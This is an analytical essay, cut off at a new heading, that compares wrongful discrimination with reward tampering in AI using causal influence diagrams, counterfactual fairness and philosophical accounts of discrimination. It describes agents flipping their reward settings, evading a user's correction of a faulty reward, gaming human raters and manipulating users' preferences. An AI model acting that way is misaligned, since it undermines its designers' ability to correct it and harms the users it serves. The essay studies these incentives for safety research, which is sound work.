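# Discrimination and Reward Tampering: Wrongful Dependence or Wrongful Incentive?

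## What do the two charges claim, and what would unite them?

Discrimination means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Courts and moral philosophers deal with it, as do computer scientists who study algorithms that make decisions about people. Reward tampering is a topic in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might do damage and how to prevent it. Designers train many artificial agents with reward, a number that should go up when the agent does what they want. An agent tampers with reward when it interferes with whatever produces that number.

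People explain the two wrongs differently. On one view, discrimination is wrong because a decision depends on a protected trait, whatever the decision-maker's aim. Tampering seems to be entirely a matter of the agent's aim, since the agent seeks control of its own reward in order to get more of it. Yet computer scientists draw both with the same kind of causal diagram, and the diagrams look much alike because each contains a path of influence that somebody thinks should be closed.

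### A grade predictor and a diamond collector

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's only objective is accuracy. It sees which high school each applicant attended, which helps because schools differ in how well they prepare people for university. In the example, race affects which school a person attends, so it also affects the predicted grade, even if the model isn't given race as an input. Race is a protected attribute here, meaning a trait that a decision-maker ought not to hold against a person. The fix in the example is to stop showing the model which school each applicant attended.

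The diamond case comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent walks around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The agent picks its actions so as to collect as much reward as it can, and two settings fix what it collects:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

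The designer intends the settings to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed, so the agent is rewarded for rocks. The agent can correct them by visiting the user, who occupies a square on the grid. But each setting is also a tile on the grid, and it flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on it. The agent gets the most reward by getting both settings to +1 and then pushing every diamond and rock it can find into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it receives 2. Under the intended settings, the same arrangement is worth 0, and the diamond alone would have been worth 1.

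The settings are one part of the agent's reward process, which is everything that produces its reward: the reward function (the rule that turns a state of the world into a number), the data the function reads, and the feedback that updates it. An agent can interfere with any of these. Flipping a tile changes the function. Holding a picture of a diamond in front of a camera would corrupt the data. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user so that the correction never comes, even though the agent touches nothing.

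Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward function. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the broad problem, in which a system does well on a faulty objective without doing the intended task. In one of their examples, a system writes a summary that misses the key points but sounds credible enough for a human rater to mark it highly. The system exploits a weakness in the rater's standards without changing them. In another, a recommender system influences its users' preferences and mood so that they engage more. Only the recommender tampers, because it changes the people whose responses determine its reward. Everitt and colleagues call cases like the summary "gaming" and exclude them from their definition of tampering.

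Drawing this line requires a judgement from outside the grid world. Somebody has to declare that those two tiles *are* the reward function and list the conditions under which it should match what the designer intended (the agent does not step on the tiles and does not dodge the user). Without that declaration, flipping a tile is just another move in a game. Similarly, somebody has to decide that race is off limits to the predictor and that exam results, say, are not.

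### Paths, counterfactuals and incentives

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects, and a causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The troublesome path for the predictor is race → school → predicted grade, and for the agent it is action → reward settings → reward. An arrow means only that one variable *can* affect another. The absence of a path is more informative because it rules out any influence. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams to show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but never to show that it has one.

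A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, describe counterfactual reasoning as taking account of what actually happened and then intervening, which means altering a variable from outside. For an applicant, this means keeping her background as it was except where race shaped it, changing her race, letting her school change in response, and looking at the new prediction. If it differs from the old one, the prediction counterfactually depends on race. If her school were held fixed, the prediction could not change, because race affects the prediction only through the school.

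In this literature, an incentive is a fact about what would serve an agent's goal, given the causal structure of its situation. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, who has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. One can work this out without examining the player's internal workings, whether the player is human or machine, as long as it is competent enough to do what helps it win.

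Two kinds of incentive matter for the comparison. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain them in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has a response incentive for the weather forecast because he has reason to let it influence his decision. He has no such reason with the arrival of the newspaper. He also has an instrumental control incentive over the state of the grass, because he has reason to use the sprinkler to change it. He has no control incentive over the weather, since he can't change it, even though he would like to. If the sprinkler happens to soak the newspaper, that is a side effect, because wetting the newspaper was not a reason to turn the sprinkler on.

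### Where each account puts the wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition, on which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. Philosophers disagree about whether "because of" refers to the decision-maker's motives or to whatever causally explains the disadvantage. The definition also leaves open whether the act is wrong. An account that could be called dependence-based takes the causal reading and adds that the dependence makes the act wrong, whatever its aim. On this account, the university's model wrongfully discriminates if its prediction would have been higher for the same applicant of another race, even if the model was trained only for accuracy. By the same reasoning, an admissions officer whose bigotry never altered a decision would have a bad character but would not have discriminated.

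On the incentive-based account, an act is wrong because the agent seeks to control something as a means to its goal. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for an agent to have such an instrumental goal: the agent can cause the event, and the event raises the reward it observes. Flipping the diamond tile meets both. An agent that flipped the tile with nothing to gain would leave the settings in the same state, but its act would not be wrong in this sense.

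*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a training method based on that distinction. The method aims to produce an agent that does not *intend* to affect some sensitive part of the world, rather than one that tries to keep that part as it was. As Ward and colleagues point out, a recommender that tries to keep a user's interests as they were might work to stop the user from developing new ones. A recommender that does not intend to affect those interests would have no reason to do this.

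The applicant objects to what influenced a decision, while the designer objects to what the agent could gain from one.

### One description for both

The label "forbidden-path influence" fits both cases because each involves influence along a causal path that ought to be closed. Race influences a prediction through the school, and an action influences reward through the settings. In its strongest form, the unifying claim is that this influence is what is wrong in both cases, and that "dependence" and "incentive" merely describe it from the two ends of a decision, its causes and its effects.

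The two cases share more than a similar drawing, because a blanket ban on influence would work in neither. A predictor that nothing about the applicant could influence would be useless, and a reward that did not respond to the agent's actions could not teach it anything. Both graphs contain permitted and forbidden paths, and a designer has to tell them apart. Everitt and colleagues describe their own problem in almost these terms. They want the agent to earn reward through the state of the world, such as where the rocks and diamonds end up, and not through the settings, because the user benefits from the first and hardly ever from the second. Similarly, the paper with the Mr Jones example says that people do not want gender to influence a hiring decision, "at least not along particular paths", and asks what to think if it does so only through a person's university degree.

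The mathematics overlaps as well. A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels only along chosen paths. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in general form in 2001. Carey and colleagues describe a refined notion of fairness under which a decision is unfair only if the protected attribute affects it along an unfair pathway. Farquhar and colleagues use Pearl's definition to write a training objective that credits an agent only for effects that bypass the sensitive part of the world. They show that several earlier proposals, on reward tampering and on other safety problems, amount to the same idea. If one remedy applies to several AI safety problems, it is natural to hope that it, or something close to it, applies to discrimination too.

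Researchers have put the two questions side by side. *Agent Incentives* opens with the question of whether an agent's policy will depend on a sensitive attribute or seek to influence some variable. It then analyses the grade predictor and, for safety, a content recommender that might manipulate its users. Hammond and colleagues ask in a single sentence whether an agent stands to gain by letting a protected attribute guide its choices, or by meddling with something that people want left alone. In 2020, Carey and colleagues had similarly paired a model that estimates a driver's accident risk from a home address (which race affects) with a social media algorithm that gains clicks by shifting its users' opinions. They treat an AI system's possible manipulation of its own objective as another case of a control incentive. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond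 and colleagues describe influence and response as causal concepts, and say that fairness, intention and manipulation all build on causality. Carey, Fox and Everitt's 2023 tutorial slides, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, also place fairness and manipulation within one causal framework.

Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey co-wrote all of those works, so their agreement shows what one research programme can express, not that separate fields have converged on the same answer. Even within this shared vocabulary, Carey and colleagues separate the two problems, assigning response incentives to fairness and control incentives to safety in their conclusion. Describing both problems in the same vocabulary is a much weaker claim than saying they are the same wrong.

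### What would count against it

A difference between the cases counts against the unifying claim only if it changes what a designer should do. It isn't enough by itself that one case involves applicants and the other a pile of rocks. The three differences that might matter are who the victim is, whether intent is part of the wrong, and what remedy works.

The applicant whose prediction was lowered has a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute whether other members of her group have one too. In the grid world, the person let down is the user, who wanted diamonds but also got rocks. A designer running a private test can perhaps accept the risk of tampering if nobody else stands to lose, but it is much harder to see how a designer could accept a risk of discrimination on the applicants' behalf. A causal graph with one path marked as closed does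 not show who could waive the objection.

Even if a designer removed every bad incentive, a poorly trained predictor might still rely on a trait that does nothing for its accuracy, and the lack of an incentive would not help the applicants it marks down. Farquhar and colleagues accept side effects on sensitive parts of the world only if those parts are stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to harm them. They give the example of a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of random fumbling. If a reward process is like that box and an admissions decision is not, the agent's designer can concentrate on the training objective, but the predictor's designer has to check the predictions.

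Neither problem's fix, as it stands, works for the other. Withholding the school closes the path from race to the prediction, but withholding the settings from the diamond agent does not stop it from gaining by stepping on the tile, because the path from action to settings to reward does not pass through anything the agent observes. Refusing to credit the predictor for effects it has through race would change nothing, since no prediction changes an applicant's race. A defender of the unifying claim can reply that both fixes close a path and differ only in which arrow they cut. How useful that reply is to a designer depends on whether the general rule is enough to find the arrow without already knowing which of the two problems one has.

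## How does one causal model express both dependence and incentive?

An ordinary causal graph can show that race affects a predicted grade, but it doesn't mark the prediction as a decision or accuracy as the goal of that decision. A causal influence diagram marks both. One can then follow the arrows in the same diagram to look for both what a decision depends on and what the decision-maker stands to gain.

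### Drawing the grade predictor

*Agent Incentives* builds its diagram of the university from three kinds of node. Structure nodes are ordinary facts about the applicant: race, sex (the paper has gender), high school, education and grade. The decision node is the predicted grade. The utility node is accuracy, which the predictor is supposed to maximise. The arrows run as follows:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

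high school → predicted grade ← sex

predicted grade → accuracy

Arrows into the decision node are information links, which show what the predictor observes when it decides. Here it observes the school and the applicant's sex, but not race, education or the grade. No arrow leaves the utility node, and the arrows form no cycles.

To make calculation possible, a structural causal influence model gives every node except the decision a function, which computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent and stand for everything the diagram leaves out, such as a family moving house. The decision-maker supplies the missing function by choosing a policy, a rule for turning what it sees (and perhaps a private coin toss) into a decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

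Once the policy is fixed, the noise terms determine every other variable, so counterfactuals are easy to define. We hold all the noise terms at some setting ε, replace the function of one variable X with a constant x, and recompute the variables downstream of X. We write D_x(ε) for the resulting decision and D(ε) for the decision without the change.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* instead uses them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

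### Dependence on race

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a property of a policy. Write o for what the decision-maker sees, a for the person's actual attribute and a′ for any other value of it. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every decision d and every combination of o and a that can occur,

Pr(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

The right-hand side is the probability of decision d for people with this applicant's o and a. To compute the left-hand side, Carey and colleagues explain, one first uses o and a to update the probabilities of the noise terms, and only then changes the attribute to a′. This changes the applicant's race while keeping the updated noise probabilities fixed. The policy is fair if the two sides are equal.

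A response incentive, by contrast, is a property of the whole task. A policy responds to X if there is at least one value x and one noise setting ε for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

For example, let race, A, be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The school H equals A except with probability 0.2, and the grade G equals H except with probability 0.1. (Education only passes on the school's effect, so the example leaves it out.) The predictor observes H and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The only optimal policy is to copy H, which is right 90% of the time. Ignoring H is right 50% of the time, because both grades are equally common.

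An applicant with A = 1 who went to school 1 gets a prediction of 1. If we change A to 0 and keep the noise fixed, her school becomes 0 and so does the prediction. For an applicant whose school did not match her race, say A = 1 and H = 0, the same change moves her to school 1 and raises the prediction to 1. The prediction therefore flips for every applicant. In the fairness formula, the chance of a 1 for an applicant with A = 1 and H = 1 is 100% on the right and 0% on the left, the largest possible gap, even though the predictions match race only 80% of the time.

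*Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. One half of the proof is short. If the attribute has no response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decision when the attribute changes, for every value of the noise. The probability of each decision therefore stays the same too, so that policy is counterfactually fair.

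The other half of the proof has to deal with policies that randomise. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for each applicant and predicts a high grade on heads for one race and on tails for the other. This policy is counterfactually fair, because the formal definition compares only probabilities and everyone has a 50% chance of a high prediction whatever their race. Yet on the same toss, each applicant would have got the opposite prediction had her race been different. The proof therefore replaces an optimal, fair policy with a deterministic one, which puts the possible decisions in a fixed order and, in each situation, takes the first that the original policy might have made. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy only randomises between equally good decisions. Since the original policy is fair, changing the attribute does not change which decisions it might make, so the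 new policy makes the same choice as before. An optimal policy therefore exists that does not respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

A predictor can also be unfair without any incentive to be. In the diagram, sex does not affect grades, so the optimal predictor ignores it. Suppose a faulty predictor copies the school for men but predicts 0 for every woman. It is right for 90% of the men and 50% of the women. A woman from school 1 would have received a prediction of 1 had she been a man, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair, but it would be more accurate if it copied the school for women too.

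Greater accuracy does not always remove unfairness, though. Suppose some applicants come from a new school whose pupils are equally likely to get either grade. A predictor could use sex to break those ties without losing any accuracy. That policy is optimal and unfair, but sex still has no response incentive, because other optimal policies ignore it. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair, and training might produce an unfair one.

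To find response incentives in the diagram, one first removes the useless information links. A link is useless if the observation gives no further information about any utility the decision can affect, once the decision and everything else the decision-maker sees are known. Once the high school is known, sex gives no further information about the grade, so the link from sex is removed and the link from the school stays. An attribute can have a response incentive only if a path still leads from it to the decision, as in race → high school → predicted grade. An older test from Kusner and colleagues checks only whether the attribute is upstream of the decision in the original diagram, so it flags both race and sex. It finds the attributes for which unfairness is possible, and the newer test narrows these to the ones for which good performance might require unfairness.

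Having a response incentive for race is also different from benefiting from seeing it. In the numerical example, a predictor that sees the school is right 90% of the time whether or not it also sees race. If the university withholds the school, the response incentive disappears and accuracy falls to 50%, but seeing race would then raise accuracy to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). *Agent Incentives* draws the same contrast from the diagrams alone, and warns that a system may infer the attribute from unexpected correlations with its other inputs. Withholding the school therefore removes the incentive only if the predictor's other inputs don't reveal race.

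### Control over the reward function

An agent's decision usually affects its utility in several ways at once. To define an instrumental control incentive over a variable X, one has to isolate the part that runs through X, and *Agent Incentives* does this with a nested counterfactual, written

U_{X_d}

This is easiest to read from the inside out. X_d is the value that X would have had if the decision had been d. U_{X_d} is the utility that results when the agent makes its actual decision but X takes the value X_d. Only X behaves as if the decision had been d. An agent that sees o has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

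E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E stands for the expected value. Carey and colleagues make it explicit that one alternative decision d for which the two sides differ is enough.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. If it works, it produces some output and leaves its reward function alone. If it tampers, it produces nothing and replaces the function with one that always returns 10.

| | Original reward function | Altered reward function |
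|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 10 |
| No output | 0 | 10 |

Working yields 1 and tampering yields 10, so the only optimal policy is to tamper. If the agent tampered but the reward function stayed as it would have been had the agent worked, the agent would produce no output and the original function would give it a reward of 0. Its whole gain from tampering therefore comes from changing the reward function. Because the reward would be 0 instead of 10, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over its reward function.

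The same test gives a different result for the output. If the agent tampers but we set the output to what it would have been had the agent worked, the altered function still returns 10. So the agent has no control incentive over the output, even though the output is the only thing its designer wanted.

A control incentive over the reward function does not mean that the agent will tamper. Suppose the altered function gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 10. The best policy is then to work, for a reward of 1. If the agent worked but the function took the value it would have had under tampering, the reward would drop to 0.5. The two sides of the definition still differ, so the control incentive remains, but it gives the agent a reason to keep the function as it is.

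That can also be a problem if the reward function is wrong. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function and foresees that a new function would change what it does later. In the diamond grid world, such an agent avoids the user's correction and keeps collecting rocks. A designer who finds a control incentive therefore still has to work out whether it leads the agent to change its reward function or to prevent changes to it.

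The graphical test is simpler than the one for response incentives. An instrumental control incentive over X requires a path from the decision through X to a utility node, such as action → reward function → reward. The test does not require removing useless information links first, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, and in both cases replacing X with X_d does not change utility.

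The definition therefore leaves out side effects such as Mr Jones's soaked newspaper, because no path leads from the newspaper to anything he was trying to achieve. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term "impact incentive" to cover such cases as well. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can push it more than a set distance from its value under some baseline policy, whether or not the agent gains from this.

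### Two sides of a decision

The protected attribute is upstream of the decision, and the reward function is downstream. A response incentive requires a path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive requires a path from the decision to the variable. Since these diagrams have no loops, no variable can have both kinds of incentive in a diagram with a single decision.

With several decisions, the separation holds only for one decision at a time. An agent might alter its reward function with its first action, then use the altered function to choose its second. The altered function is downstream of the first decision and upstream of the second. An incentive can also depend on the agent's other decisions. In Carey's example, a lock with two dials opens at 9–9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial only if the first is at 9, because otherwise no setting of the second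 will open the lock.

Neither position in the causal model makes influence wrong in itself, and the mathematics is the same whether the variable is race or a shutdown button. *Agent Incentives* points out that people may well want an AI system to have a response incentive for its shutdown button. An employer would also like the agent in the work example to have a control incentive over its output.

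The definitions also describe different things. Counterfactual fairness describes a given policy without reference to utility. Someone who holds the dependence-based account can therefore apply it to a finished predictor without knowing what the predictor was trained to do, provided they have a causal model of the applicants. Incentives describe what all optimal policies have in common, so defining them requires a utility, but a designer can check for them before training anything. Carey and colleagues see this as the main attraction of incentives, because the check covers a whole way of training and not just one trained model.

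The fairness theorem connects these two levels only for response incentives, not for control incentives. The grade predictor has a response incentive for race but cannot have a control incentive over it. The theorem shows that an objective can require dependence on race, but not that the predictor has an incentive to control anything, so it doesn't support the idea that discrimination and tampering are the same wrong.

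In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) suggest judging discrimination by what the decision-maker's objective gives it reason to find out, so the framework doesn't require anyone to judge discrimination by dependence and tampering by aims. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women, but women had applied to more competitive departments.

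Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other wants to skew the student body by gender and uses department as a stand-in. The causal path gender → department → admission is the same in both, but the first university would gain nothing from learning an applicant's gender, while the second might. Everitt and colleagues propose that this difference could make the second university guilty of treating people differently by gender. Path-specific fairness would instead label the path itself as fair or unfair. The authors accept that outsiders may not know a university's objective, but point out that someone training a model knows what the model is optimising.

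Carey and colleagues later suggested combining the two tests, so that an objective creates an incentive for unfairness only if the system would gain from learning the attribute and every optimal policy responds to it. Under this combined test, the grade predictor's objective in the numerical example creates no such incentive, because seeing race would not improve on its 90%, yet the predictor is as unfair as possible by the standard of counterfactual fairness. Both verdicts come from the same diagram and numbers, so choosing between them requires a view about what makes discrimination wrong.

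### What the arrows leave open

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. The tampering agent's diagram has a path from its action through output to reward, but the agent has no control incentive over output. Similarly, if grades matched schools only half the time, the path from race to the prediction would remain, but copying the school would no longer help the predictor, so the response incentive would disappear.

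The graphical tests are still as good as any test based on arrows alone. Whenever a diagram contains the path a test checks for, *Agent Incentives* shows how to choose functions and noise for that diagram so that the incentive exists. This is easy for control. Let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1, and giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers utility to 0.

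It is less clear how often a path comes with an incentive in practice. In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues thought that nearly every choice of numbers would probably produce one, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence. Carey still listed this as an open question in 2024. Even if they are right, the incentive could be tiny, and the arrows don't show how strong it is.

The answer can also depend on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary, even when the machine is the same. Carey discusses a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent that maximises reward, the state of the world after its action lies on the path to reward, and the agent may have a control incentive over that state. But the modeller could also treat only the inner component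 that picks the highest estimate as the agent. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the effect on the next state becomes a side effect.

I think this is a serious problem for an incentive-based account, because it makes the wrong depend partly on how we choose to describe the system. Counterfactual fairness avoids this problem because its definition has no utility node to move.

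Another weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it depends on how the noise works. In the numerical example, every applicant's prediction flips because the noise determines whether her school matches her race. If race instead determined the school for 60% of applicants and a coin toss determined it for the other 40%, schools would still match race 80% of the time. An experiment that assigned race at random, if one were possible, would also give the same proportions as before. But a change of race would flip the prediction for only 60% of applicants.

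Carey notes that, in general, two models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals. Sometimes the verdict depends on which model is correct. If schools matched race exactly half the time, the same data would fit both a world in which changing anyone's race would change her school and a world in which it would change nobody's. Copying the school would be unfair to everyone in the first world and to no one in the second.

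Instrumental control incentives face the same objection in principle, since U_{X_d} combines the agent's actual decision with the consequences of another one. In practice the problem is often smaller for software. The designer wrote the reward function and can rerun a simulated episode with the same random numbers and a different reward function, while the university cannot rerun an applicant's schooling.

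## Is discrimination wrong whatever the decision-maker is aiming at?

Moral philosophers usually study what makes discrimination wrong using simpler cases than the grade predictor. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer dislikes women and fires an employee because she is a woman. He treats her sex as a reason to fire her, and her sex also causes her to lose her job. Cases where only one of these is true show whether the employer's state of mind matters.

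### Two readings of "because of"

On the motivational reading, an employer disadvantages someone because of her sex if he sees her as a woman and treats that as a reason for what he does. It doesn't have to be his main reason. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds that an employer who fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take time off after a pregnancy still discriminates, even if he mainly wants a fully staffed workplace. The employer also doesn't have to think badly of the people he excludes. A restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of one race because his customers are racist may only want to make a profit.

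So even the motivational reading does not require any particular aim. It concerns what the employer treated as a reason, and an employer can treat race as a reason while pursuing almost any goal.

On the explanatory reading, the trait need only causally explain the disadvantage, whether or not the employer had it in mind. The usual test is counterfactual dependence, here whether a woman who was fired would have kept her job if she had been a man. This test has trouble with backup causes. Suppose she had also leaked trade secrets, and a more senior manager would have fired her for that if her employer had not fired her first. She would have lost her job even as a man, yet the employer who fired her for being a woman still seems to have discriminated. A causal model can handle this case if it gives each manager's decision its own node. Her employer's decision then depends on her sex even though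 her unemployment does not, provided he would otherwise have left the matter to his superior.

Eidelson raises a different problem, which is that the explanatory reading needs some way to pick out the relevant causes of a decision. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs, then the grandparents' teaching is one of the causes of the refusal. But it would be strange to say that the landlord refused her because of that teaching. The explanatory reading also needs a rule for what to hold fixed when we imagine changing the trait.

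The motivational reading also covers a case that a simple causal model misses. If an employer mistakes a man for a woman and fires him for that reason, the employer has discriminated by sex. But the man would also have lost his job if he had been a woman, so the decision does not depend on his actual sex. To capture this case, the model needs a separate variable for the employer's belief.

### The case against aims

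The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, argues that what decision-makers aim at is irrelevant to whether they wrongfully discriminate. Her claim is only about aims, so other mental states could still matter, because a decision can be biased without anyone aiming at bias.

Her example is the screen that orchestras use at auditions. A director who wants to judge only the playing might still want a screen, because a stereotype could unconsciously affect how the director hears a performance. The musician's sex would then influence the decision without anyone intending it, so people can classify others by sex unintentionally.

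Intention may still be what makes a classification wrong. Hellman approaches this possibility through the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic thinking about just war. The doctrine holds that causing a foreseen but unintended harm can be permissible if the good effect is large enough. In the standard example, it permits a pilot to bomb a munitions factory knowing that nearby civilians will die, but doesn't permit a pilot to set out to kill the same number of civilians.

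The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that people who find this convincing are confusing the act with the agent. She imagines a doctor who gives a patient a painkiller in the hope of killing him. The doctor is incompetent, and the drug is in fact safe and relieves the pain. It would be odd to conclude that a kinder doctor may give this patient the drug but this one may not, because his intention makes him a bad person but doesn't make giving the drug wrong.

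Hellman admits that the comparison is imperfect. The patient needs that drug, whereas an employer with several good applicants may hire any of them, so it may seem that only a bad intention could make the employer's choice wrong. She replies that someone selling a house may turn a buyer down for poor credit, or decide not to sell at all. But if he turns the buyer down because the buyer is black, race has affected a decision it should not have affected. Hellman thinks this makes the refusal wrong, whether or not the seller wanted race to play a part.

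Hellman's clearest pair of cases involves two employers. One deliberately breaks ties in favour of white applicants. The other tries to hire the best person but unconsciously undervalues the achievements of non-white applicants, and ends up hiring the same people. Race counts against the non-white applicants in both cases. Hellman allows that the first employer may deserve more blame, but she thinks both used race in their decisions.

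Hellman then considers a law school that prefers local applicants because this improves its students' performance. Studies later show that the policy works by reducing the number of minority students. She thinks the school should ask whether better performance is a good enough reason for a policy that works this way. The answer is the same whether the school planned this or didn't know. She treats redlining, in which lenders refuse mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, the same way.

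Hellman's question is about what happens after the decision, so it is closer to the incentive-based account than her rejection of intentions might suggest. The relevant path is:

local preference → number of minority students → performance

The school benefits *through* the exclusion. An instrumental control incentive has this same structure, and it doesn't require a conscious purpose. One can therefore agree with Hellman that intentions don't matter and still object to how a policy achieves its goal.

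### A sexist firing that harms nobody

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of the firing case without the bad results. The woman finds a better-paid job. Her old employer convincingly blames her performance, nobody ever learns his real motive, and women as a group are no worse off. The firing still seems wrong, and many philosophers conclude that disrespect can make discrimination wrong even if nobody suffers.

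In 1992, the legal theorist Larry Alexander proposed that a discriminator shows disrespect by acting on a false belief that the victim has lower moral worth. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected with an example that assumes, for the sake of argument, that animals and humans have equal moral status. Two scientists carry out the same painful experiments on animals. One believes that animals matter less than humans, while the other believes they are our equals and experiments on them anyway. The scientist with the false belief does not seem more disrespectful than the other.

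In Eidelson's theory, the employer disrespects the woman by failing to give her interests equal weight when he decides what to do. He treats her sex as a reason to discount them when it isn't one. The disrespect does not depend on his having false beliefs. Eidelson can also say that the scientist who knows better is worse, because that scientist adds contempt to the same failure.

Alexander later gave up his account. He accepted the view, defended by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that people's reasons affect how much praise or blame they deserve but not whether their acts are permissible. For example, rescuing a drowning person is permissible even if the rescuer does it in the hope of a reward. If this view has no exceptions, the sexist employer has a contemptible character but did nothing impermissible.

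Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination. Employers have wide discretion over whom to fire, he argued in 2008, but firing someone for being a woman is impermissible even if firing her would otherwise be permissible. Hellman had used one of his earlier papers to argue the opposite. In that paper, Scanlon says that breaking a promise for money is wrong because of the promise, not the greed. Hellman concludes that hiring by race is wrong because race should not affect hiring, not because the employer intends it to.

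In 2025, Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak offered an explanation of why discrimination might be an exception. They accept that bad attitudes do not generally make permissible acts wrong. But when people act on such attitudes by discriminating against a marginalised group, their acts are part of what gives the group its unjustly lower standing. It therefore isn't clear that the employer can defend himself by pointing out that the firing had no further effects. This explanation covers only marginalised groups, so someone who thinks it equally wrong to fire a man out of dislike for men would need another.

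The harmless firing involves both motive and dependence, so it does not favour motives over dependence. The employer would have kept a man in the same job, so Hellman can object to the firing without mentioning the employer's attitude. A case with the attitude but no dependence is a better test. Hellman describes an orchestra director who wants to keep Asian musicians out but has to judge from behind a screen. The director rewards passion over technique, mistakenly believing that Asian musicians are less passionate. The orchestra's racial composition ends up the same as it would have been under another policy.

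Hellman concludes that the director has a bad character and may have abused her position, but has not wrongfully discriminated. This seems right, because a technically brilliant player who lost out would have the same complaint whatever their race.

### Bias without a bad aim

Implicit bias is the reverse case, because the decision depends on the trait although the decision-maker has no bad aim. It can produce unintentional direct discrimination. The discrimination is direct because a representation of the person's trait leads to the disadvantage, even if the decision-maker disavows the bias.

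Alexander's 1992 theory has difficulty with implicit bias, because an employer who sincerely believes in equality may still be biased. Eidelson replies that a representation can work as a motivating reason without the person noticing. But this reply makes conscious and unconscious discrimination the same kind of act, though people seem more responsible when they discriminate consciously. The explanatory reading covers implicit bias easily, since the trait made a difference to the result.

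In *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination*, Rona Dinur takes a position between these. She holds that a wrongful discriminatory act combines different treatment of two groups with a discriminatory mental state, but that this state need only influence what the person does. In one example, a police officer who associates Black people with crime sees an ambiguous object in a Black suspect's hand as a gun, and shoots. The officer would have seen the same object as harmless in a white suspect's hand. The association affected the officer's behaviour, but the officer did not treat the thought "Black people are criminals" as a reason to shoot.

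A shopkeeper who shouts at a Roma woman to get out treats her own prejudice as a reason. She may have absorbed it from the people around her and never thought about it much. But by acting on it she commits herself to it, because what she does makes sense only if the prejudice is true. Dinur calls this endorsement and argues that it makes the act itself worse, apart from how much blame the shopkeeper deserves. On Dinur's account, an employer who deliberately favours white applicants because he believes they are superior also does something worse than one who favours them unconsciously. Hellman, by contrast, thinks that if a policy is wrong, adopting it deliberately is no worse than adopting it by accident.

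Dinur does not think the debate about double effect can settle this, because that debate is about whether intentions affect the permissibility of acts with terrible results, and Dinur is asking how bad an act is. A homeowner may have the right to refuse to sell to members of some group, but it may still be morally bad of her to refuse because of their group. Dinur compares this with telling colleagues something embarrassing about a coworker. Whether that counts as humiliating him depends partly on whether the speaker feels contempt for him.

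I find this comparison plausible, but it does not refute Hellman's view. In each of Dinur's examples, the act that seems worse comes from someone with a worse attitude, so Hellman can say that we are judging the person rather than the act. The disagreement makes little difference to someone who lost a job to unconscious bias, because Dinur and Hellman both think that unintentional discrimination can be wrong.

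### A height rule adopted to remove women

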